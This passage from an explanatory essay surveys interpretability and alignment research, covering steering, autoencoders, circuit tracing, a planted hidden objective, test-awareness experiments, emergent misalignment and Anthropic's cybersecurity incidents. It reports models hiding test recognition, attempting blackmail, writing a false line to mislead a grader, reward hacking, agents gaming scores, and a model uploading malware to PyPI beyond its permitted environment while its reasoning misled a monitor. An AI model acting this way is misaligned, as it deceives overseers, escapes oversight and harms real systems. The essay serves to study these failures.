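comes out close to 1 for the tests and close to 0 for the conversations. Here w·h is the sum of all the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and p is the estimated probability that the text is a test. The calculation is cheap enough that a company might run it on everything a model writes.

A probe can measure the wrong thing when the two sets of examples differ in a way the researcher overlooked. If the tests are all long and the conversations all short, the probe may just measure length. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

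Steering is a way to find out. The researcher adds a direction, v, to the activations while the model is running:

h(new) = h(old) + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the concept. Researchers often compute v as the difference between the average activations on prompts that describe a test and those on matching prompts that describe real use. They then compare the model's behaviour with and without the change. Similarly, when Transluce suppressed the activations for Bible verses, its model stopped saying that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9.

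If α is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. The direction may also represent more than the researcher intended. Suppressing "this is a test" could also suppress some general suspicion, and a change in behaviour would not show which of them mattered. Comparing the result with a random direction of the same size rules out that any disturbance would have had the same effect, but it doesn't separate the two explanations.

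### Sparse autoencoders

To use a probe or a steering direction, a researcher has to know which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find concepts that nobody has named in advance. It is a separate, simpler network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of features:

ĥ = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ

Here ĥ is the rebuilt version of h, vᵢ is the direction of feature number i, fᵢ is how active that feature is (zero or more), n is the number of features and b is a constant. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

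L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second penalises the total activity of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one description of h has an error of 0.10 and a total activity of 8, while a simpler one has an error of 0.25 and a total activity of 3. With λ at 0.05, their scores are 0.50 and 0.40, so the simpler description has the lower, better score. With λ at 0.01, the scores are 0.18 and 0.28, so the more detailed one is better. The features found therefore depend partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

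Features come without labels, so a person or another AI model reads the passages where a feature is most active and guesses what they have in common. Some concepts have no corresponding feature.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how the company uses these tools. Researchers find a conversation in which a model did something worrying, look for features that were active in it, and use those features as probes on other conversations. But even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern grammar or the choice of a particular word. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation first. In one example, a small model claimed that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the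 most active averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were worse for picking out that turn from ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary features. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

The best-known negative result about sparse autoencoders comes from Google DeepMind, where Neel Nanda's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) writes that the team first measured its progress by how well the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activations, and that he doesn't think he learned much that way. When the team then tried them on practical tasks, they did worse than linear probes and steering if the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or manipulate, but Nanda calls them "actually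 pretty great" for generating hypotheses when researchers had no idea why a model was behaving oddly.

One likely reason is that a probe learns from labelled examples of exactly what it has to detect, whereas an autoencoder has to account for everything in the activations. The autoencoder may split the concept among several features or miss it. The result gives developers good reason to start with a probe when they want to monitor for a known danger. It matters less in an audit, where the auditor doesn't yet know what is wrong. Because of the result, Nanda's team also stopped aiming for near-complete understanding and began judging its methods by objective tasks.

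### Tracing a circuit

A list of active features does not explain how a model gets from a question to its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

The researchers first built a substitute for part of the model, using a method that a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes. The substitute imitates the layers of neurons but uses 30 million features, many of which a person can interpret. It never matches the original exactly, so the researchers added correction terms, which nobody can interpret. They also kept the model's attention, which moves information from one word to another, as it was in the original run. Then they calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, discarded the weak links and grouped related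 features by hand. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.

Researchers gave a model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It might have worked out the state first and then its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In a graph of the model's internal features, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that made the model more likely to name a capital city. Together, that group and the Texas features led to "Austin". The graph also included a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

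This graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the real one. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave an answer that wasn't a capital. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they replaced the Texas features with these as the model processed the Dallas prompt, it answered "Sacramento". If the model had only been reciting a memorised sentence about Dallas, replacing the Texas features should not have produced the capital of California.

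The same method gave evidence that the model plans some rhymes in advance. Lindsey and colleagues asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and suppressing them changed the ending. The researchers had guessed that the model would look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, because a language model writes one token at a time. They found planned words like this in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the substitute may have lacked the right features.

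Attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even they explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing. So although a traced circuit can be good evidence that a mechanism exists, failing to find one is weak evidence that the mechanism is absent.

### Turning activations into words

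Features and graphs take a specialist a long time to read. In May 2026 Anthropic researchers described a way to get plain sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first receives an activation, h, and writes a short description of it, z. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error,

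L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the second copy's attempt. The idea is that a description which allows someone to rebuild the activation must contain much of the information in it.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To avoid this, the researchers first trained both copies on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages and described what a language model might be processing at the point where each one broke off. This got the copies about 30% to 40% of the way from a crude guess (always answering with the average activation) to a perfect reconstruction. Further training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

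The method helped researchers audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered an English question in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before any plausible clue appeared in the question. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

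They also repeated the rabbit experiment on Opus 4.6. The descriptions at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", turned both versions of the text back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then tended to end the couplet with "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time and some verses were odd.

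The main weakness is that the descriptions contain made-up claims. When the text was about Korean history, for instance, a description named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred over several tokens. But they could check only claims about the text the model was reading. Nobody can look up the right answer for a claim about the model's internal state, which is the kind an auditor cares about. Each activation also takes about 500 tokens to describe, so the method becomes impractical for more than about ten thousand tokens of a conversation.

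Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, get words from activations without a second model to write them. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activations there would change the model's final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. Averaged over a thousand prompts, these effects form a table of numbers called a Jacobian:

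J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's last step gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens.

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, produced "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the model's internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", its answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unstated middle step, swaps of this kind changed the answer to the matching new one 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the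 time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Another of their experiments shows that finding information in a model does not establish that the model uses it. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever task they set about the passage. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When asked to name a famous author in the language of the passage, the model now said Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that routine processing can bypass the words in the lens, and that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass them too. The lens also covers only concepts that the model can express in a single token.

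The words these methods produce can also mislead. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculating tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. In the natural-language descriptions, references to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. When Gurnee and colleagues examined a similar case, the Jacobian lens produced "hiding" even before the tool had returned its wrong answer. They trace the word to the model's instructions, which described the tool's output as private. An auditor who hadn't read those instructions could easily have taken the word as a sign that the model was planning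 to deceive.

Outsiders can check some of this work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions for open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model. But most findings about Claude come from Anthropic, and other researchers cannot examine the same activations.

In November 2026 Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford and his colleagues published a survey of mechanistic interpretability that proposes five criteria for an explanation. According to the University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer*, an explanation should accurately identify the processes behind a behaviour, cover them completely, be consistent, stand up to testing and be easy to understand. No current method does well on all five, and all do poorly on completeness. Natural-language descriptions are the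 easiest to understand but often get details wrong. Attribution graphs are much harder to read but yield predictions that researchers can test on the real model.

### The search for a planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether these tools help auditors find a fault that nobody has pointed out. They planted a fault in a model, and several teams found it, some of them with interpretability tools. Amodei cited this exercise as evidence of progress.

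The planted objective was to get high scores from reward models, the automatic scorers that companies use in training, by exploiting their mistakes. The researchers first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared. These included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor could easily notice that the model put chocolate in strange places, but it was hard to discover the common reason for its odd habits.

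Some of the human teams could examine the model's internals, while others could only talk to it. Later researchers have given the same task to AI agents, which can run the search many times and so make it easier to compare tools. In an experiment by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the faulty model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. This raised the suspicion that the first autoencoder had mainly been an indirect way to search the training data for text that revealed the fault.

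Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on general data without those documents. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original exercise. The agent could question the faulty model and, depending on the run, use one of the interpretability tools or search the training data. To succeed, it had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

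Agents with the natural language autoencoder could do this without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and then read descriptions that connected the chocolate with known biases of reward models. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any version of the test. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that linked them.

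Plain text search worked well when the agent had the right data. Agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. The natural language autoencoder gave them no advantage and was nearly a distraction. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse, because they tended to assume the fault had started there. Interpretability was therefore most valuable to auditors without the training data, which people outside the company usually don't have. But those auditors would still need access to the model's activations, which companies also rarely give to outsiders.

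The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. A natural language autoencoder trained on activations from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models in its descriptions. One trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model described the individual habits but not the reason for them. An auditor who chose the later layer could have missed the objective, and in a real audit nobody would know which layer was right.

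Gurnee and colleagues tried the Jacobian lens on the same faulty model. They looked for "reward" and "bias" among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers. Both appeared regularly, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", and neither appeared in a version of the model without the planted objective. The difference is clear, but the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have to recognise that they mattered among many ordinary words, such as "chat" and "assistant".

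The same researchers also examined a model whose fault had developed more naturally. It had read documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and became misaligned in other ways without being trained to. On 40 ordinary programming requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the lens at the start of its answers, while almost none appeared for a normal version of the model. Later safety training reduced these words but did not remove them, which fits the model's continued misbehaviour on some programming tasks. However, the words were already common after the model had read the documents and before it learned to cheat, so some of them may reflect what it had read about rather than an intention to deceive.

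### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Anthropic compared versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from different stages of training and found that features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger, though nobody had planted them, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. These features were active when the model read emails that Anthropic had written to tempt it into blackmail.

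The researchers then used steering to suppress the model's recognition of tests. Hua, who was working on a similar project, explains that the researchers used features from a sparse autoencoder and directions from pairs of prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real. The model said less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes two scenarios in which the model behaved differently when its internal feature for fake or suspicious content was suppressed. In one, the model had to train a content filter in competition with others and had access to private user data marked "do not use". It normally left the data alone, but with the feature suppressed it used the data and wrote that it was violating the company's policy. In the other, the model managed a mine that was polluting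 villagers' water. It normally identified the situation as a test and refused to take part, but with the feature suppressed it kept maximising production after a clinic had reported 47 patients with acute poisoning.

These results confirmed part of Apollo's suspicion, since recognising tests had made the model's behaviour look better than it otherwise would have. But they don't show that the model was trying to fool its examiners, because, as Anthropic points out, recognising a test may simply remind a model of its ethical principles. Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least about as well as the earlier models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 in every version of the experiment.

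The features seem to have only a small effect on behaviour when the model runs without steering. Anthropic ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each of 100 tempting scenarios. In runs where the model did not mention a test, the strength of the features only weakly predicted whether it would misbehave. Steering pushes a feature well outside its usual range, so it can show that the feature affects behaviour, but not how large that effect normally is.

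Nanda regards this work as a good example of useful interpretability, and stresses that the crudest technique, subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another, was enough to make the model treat a test as real. That is a fair account of the steering, but the features for suspicious content came from a sparse autoencoder. Without them, the researchers would have had less reason to think that the model's recognition of tests had grown during training. This fits Nanda's own finding that sparse autoencoders are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for acting on them.

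In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the blackmail part of the experiment on Sonnet 4.5, using the Jacobian lens. They collected words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" that had appeared in the lens while the model read the scenario, and removed the corresponding directions from the model's activations. They ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times.

| | Unmodified model | Test-related words removed |
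|---|---|---|
| Model said it was in a test | 71% of runs | 3% of runs |
| Model attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The rise from 0 to 13 is unlikely to be due to chance. But all 180 runs were variations on one story, so the 7% rate doesn't estimate how often the model would blackmail someone in real use. The model still refused in most of the modified runs, usually because it considered blackmail wrong. Its good behaviour in the original test was therefore mostly genuine, and partly a result of recognising the test.

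Anthropic had acted on this kind of doubt before that experiment, when it released Claude Haiku 4.5. It chose not to report the model's full results on a set of tests involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model often said it recognised that it was being tested. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company explains that it assumed the model also recognised the tests when it didn't say so, and did not trust the results to represent real situations. The company based this assumption on what the model wrote rather than on a measurement.

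Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tried to measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response, had the natural language autoencoder describe the activations, and counted the model as aware of a test if any of the 50 descriptions referred to one. By this measure, the model recognised a test in more than 5% of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, it never mentioned a test in its written output. The method also flagged 2 of 50 real programming sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

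The researchers could not check these figures against true values, so they checked whether the figures moved in the expected direction. The figures rose when the researchers steered the model towards recognising tests and fell when they steered it away. They also fell or stayed the same when the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The absolute numbers are less reliable because the method misses some cases. On the blackmail test, it detected recognition less often than the model openly stated it.

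The descriptions also revealed reasoning about tests during training. Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using macros, a type of shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. Its written output contained no explanation, but the text generated from its activations mentioned a grader and described the false line as a way to mislead it.

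Anthropic reports that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. The model also mentions tests openly much more often than earlier models did. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

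## Has finding the cause of a fault led to a fix?

Explaining a fault is most useful to a developer if it leads to a repair. Researchers have gone furthest from explanation towards repair with emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

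Betley and colleagues narrowed down the cause by changing the training data. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the original insecure answers when the user had asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, so the code alone could not explain the misbehaviour. The researchers suggested that the misbehaviour depended on what the answers implied about the assistant. Someone who slips flaws into a trusting user's program is probably malicious, but someone who supplies them to a teacher need not be.

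### The "toxic persona"

Researchers at OpenAI looked for that malicious character inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first showed that the fault did not depend on code, since training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also caused it. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money and listed robbing a bank first. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on another model, o3-mini. Because a reward is a single number and carries very little information, Wang and colleagues suspected that the model already had some representation of general bad behaviour for the training to draw on.

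To find the cause of the misalignment, researchers compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They recorded which features were active while the model answered 44 questions, picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each one. This left ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful was active on text spoken by morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better.

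Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code, so fine-tuning on insecure code makes the model more likely to imitate the malicious character, including its other habits.

Later work mostly supports this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and brought misaligned ones back close to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant directions before anyone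 had trained a misaligned version of the model, so they are less likely to be just a by-product of the fault.

The details are still disputed. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. It suggests testing this by training a model on harmful data while preserving its other characters, to see whether the assistant still turns bad.

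### A repair that can hide the fault

Wang and colleagues repaired the GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code by training it on only about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%, but did less to stop the model from writing insecure code.

However, this repair did not use the toxic persona feature. A developer would probably try training a badly behaved model on good examples first, and it would have worked just as well if nobody had studied the model's internals. The explanation does help make sense of the result, since a few good answers may be enough to bring back the helpful character.

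Such repairs may also be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When instructed to format its answers as Python code, which resembled its training on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without that instruction. That rate is still low, and they retrained the model on conversations rather than secure code, so they did not directly test OpenAI's repair. But Wang and colleagues at OpenAI judged their repair by the model's answers to ordinary questions, and such a test can miss remaining misalignment.

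Mixing good examples with the bad ones from the start left much more of the fault in place. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data and harmless conversation the rest, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions with the Python cue. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes containing poison. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

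These results suggest that the model learns when to act as a bad character, which complicates the idea that training switches a single such character on or off. A developer who doesn't know what the bad examples had in common won't know which questions to ask the model to reveal the behavior.

### Telling a model that it may cheat

Insecure code was an artificial choice of training data, but in November 2025 Anthropic researchers reported a version of the fault that could arise from ordinary training. It began with reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A model that learned to do this on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. In milder results from OpenAI, Wang and colleagues found that learning to cheat on real programming problems did not make a model broadly misaligned, but did make it more likely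 to deceive people and sabotage oversight.

Developers can't remove every training task on which cheating is possible, so the Anthropic researchers tried changing the instructions instead, a method called inoculation prompting. They told the model that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. Training still rewarded the cheating, but a model that cheats with permission isn't breaking any rule, so it is less likely to learn that it is the kind of assistant that breaks rules. Serious misalignment almost disappeared, and Anthropic confirmed that it already used the method to train Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*.

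Here an idea about the cause does seem to have mattered to the fix. Few people would try to improve a model's behavior by telling it that it is allowed to cheat unless they suspected that it was inferring things about itself from its training. But that idea is about what training teaches, and someone could reach it without finding a feature inside the model, by comparing datasets as Betley and colleagues did with the teaching examples.

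Inoculation can also leave a hidden fault. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which gave the model an outside reason for the bad code. It then behaved much better on ordinary questions, but even innocent instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought the misalignment back. A GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching examples, which had seemed harmless, also gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question came with similar talk of preparing a class.

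The danger may be smaller for Claude. Dubiński and colleagues expect that Anthropic's training has a model learn from its own answers, whereas most of their experiments used answers from other sources. When they trained GPT-4.1 to tell obvious lies using its own answers, repeating the training instruction produced misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the answers came from another model. Instructions similar or opposite to the training instruction no longer had any effect. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

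### Ten repairs by trial and error

A developer that can measure a fault can try many remedies and keep the best one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) automated this approach in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce each of ten known failures in a small open model. The failures included deception, giving in to jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

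Five agents worked on a failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results and repeated this for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

c = (s − b) / (1 − b)

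The model's scores before and after training are b and s, and a perfect score is 1. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to a perfect score, so c = 0.5. The program combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 50% of the gap on each of two benchmarks gives a combined 50%, while closing 90% on one and 10% on the other gives 30%. The program disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

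The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. They also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people made proposals. Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The size of the advantage also depends on which human result is used. For deception, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, the automated methods closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the average human idea. The summary also reports that Claude's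 best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

The agents benefited from earlier research, though they did not need an account of why each model misbehaved. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Some of the agents' methods came from interpretability. To get cleaner examples, they steered the model's activations away from sycophancy while it wrote them. Against jailbreaks, they combined safety training with changes to an internal direction that earlier researchers had linked to refusal. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each version only once.

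In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap on a set of simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. The measure covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the attempt is not a substitute for the full training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

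### Why Claude attacked real systems

Anthropic had no benchmark for what went wrong in its cybersecurity tests. Its first account of the break-ins, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described them as closer to operational failures. A partner had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet, and Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic added a fourth incident from January and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

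In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs, while insisting in its chain of thought that the internet around it was fake. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to other copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

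The investigators then replayed parts of the incident with changes. Just before the model settled on its plan, they added evidence that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went outside its permitted environment in about 45% of replays, much as before. Its belief that it was in a simulation therefore does not explain its behavior well. Only an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet always stopped the model from uploading the software by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload it in 22% of replays.

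Anthropic attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing a task. These terms describe the model's behaviour more accurately than "it thought it was in a simulation", but they do not explain why training produced the behaviour.

Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activations. Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences, produced sentences indicating that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called it simulated. Another tool found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated and at 8.2% in comparable sentences. Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive on its own and only "weakly suggestive" that the model had doubts it did not express.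 The autoencoders' sentences may be invented, and one that mentions "building a justification" could simply be accurately summarizing a passage in which the model is writing an argument. Anthropic's researchers trust the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more, mainly because they have more experience with those kinds of evidence.

The investigators did not find a single root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 2% to 3% of the Mythos 5 training episodes they checked, but did not become more common as training went on, so the training was probably not rewarding them directly. The investigators did regret the decision to release a version of Mythos 5 trained without tasks designed to teach it to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for giving up when a task was impossible. Anthropic chose that version over one trained with those tasks because employees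 found it much more usable, although it did slightly worse in alignment tests.

Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that leaving out those tasks was a mistake. To test this, it resumed training from a midway point with a wider range of such tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This is good evidence that the training helps, but it does not show that the few early tasks Anthropic left out would have prevented the attack.

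In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so in 31% and 33%. The diagnosis can't explain the improvement, because Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely until it investigated the incidents. The improvement came from other changes to training, probably including more tasks about boundaries and fewer that a model could cheat on. Part of the evidence that reducing cheating helped comes from an experiment in which a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat carried out a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack in 38% of runs. None of the company's released models did so.

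The inquiry did lead to other changes. Anthropic now tests models on impossible tasks that contain conflicting evidence about whether the environment is real. It also found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. Anthropic plans to make the monitor harder to mislead, and has given METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation.

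### When trial and error is enough

None of these repairs depended on a detailed account of a model's internal mechanism. Trial and error worked well when researchers could measure the fault and try many fixes. Chen and colleagues, for example, had public benchmarks and half-hour training runs. They expect more difficulty with rare failures that have no benchmark, and with failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days.

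Agents can also cheat to raise a score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent submitted the same model again in the hope of a luckier result. In an earlier Anthropic study, automated researchers cheated in ways the company had not anticipated. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that the greater danger comes from research that people find hard to judge. If agents improve their work until reviewers approve it, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to notice. Checks that do not depend on the same score are most valuable for this kind of research.

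OpenAI's persona research offers some evidence that looking inside a model can give early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on a mix of secure and insecure code, its answers to their questions showed no misalignment until insecure code made up 75% of the data. But the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active at 5%. It was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat on programming problems, even though that model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

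A later experiment suggests that the feature's early signal came from a real fault that ordinary questions had missed. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers when a question included the Python cue. The two experiments don't match exactly, because Dubiński and colleagues used harmless conversation in place of secure code. Even so, a developer who had seen the signal would have had a reason to keep looking. Wang and colleagues had an easier task than most auditors, however, because they already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for and could compare the model with a version without the fault.

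### Does the same knowledge make models more capable?

The objection that safety research also speeds up capability is partly about measurement. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks rose with their general ability. A company could therefore present gains in general ability as progress in safety.

The newer results show that this is not true of every safety measure. In the simulated incident, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 33% of runs, compared with 12% for Claude Sonnet 5 and a much higher share for Mythos 5. General ability cannot explain that order, because Mythos 5.1 was the most capable model in Anthropic's comparison.

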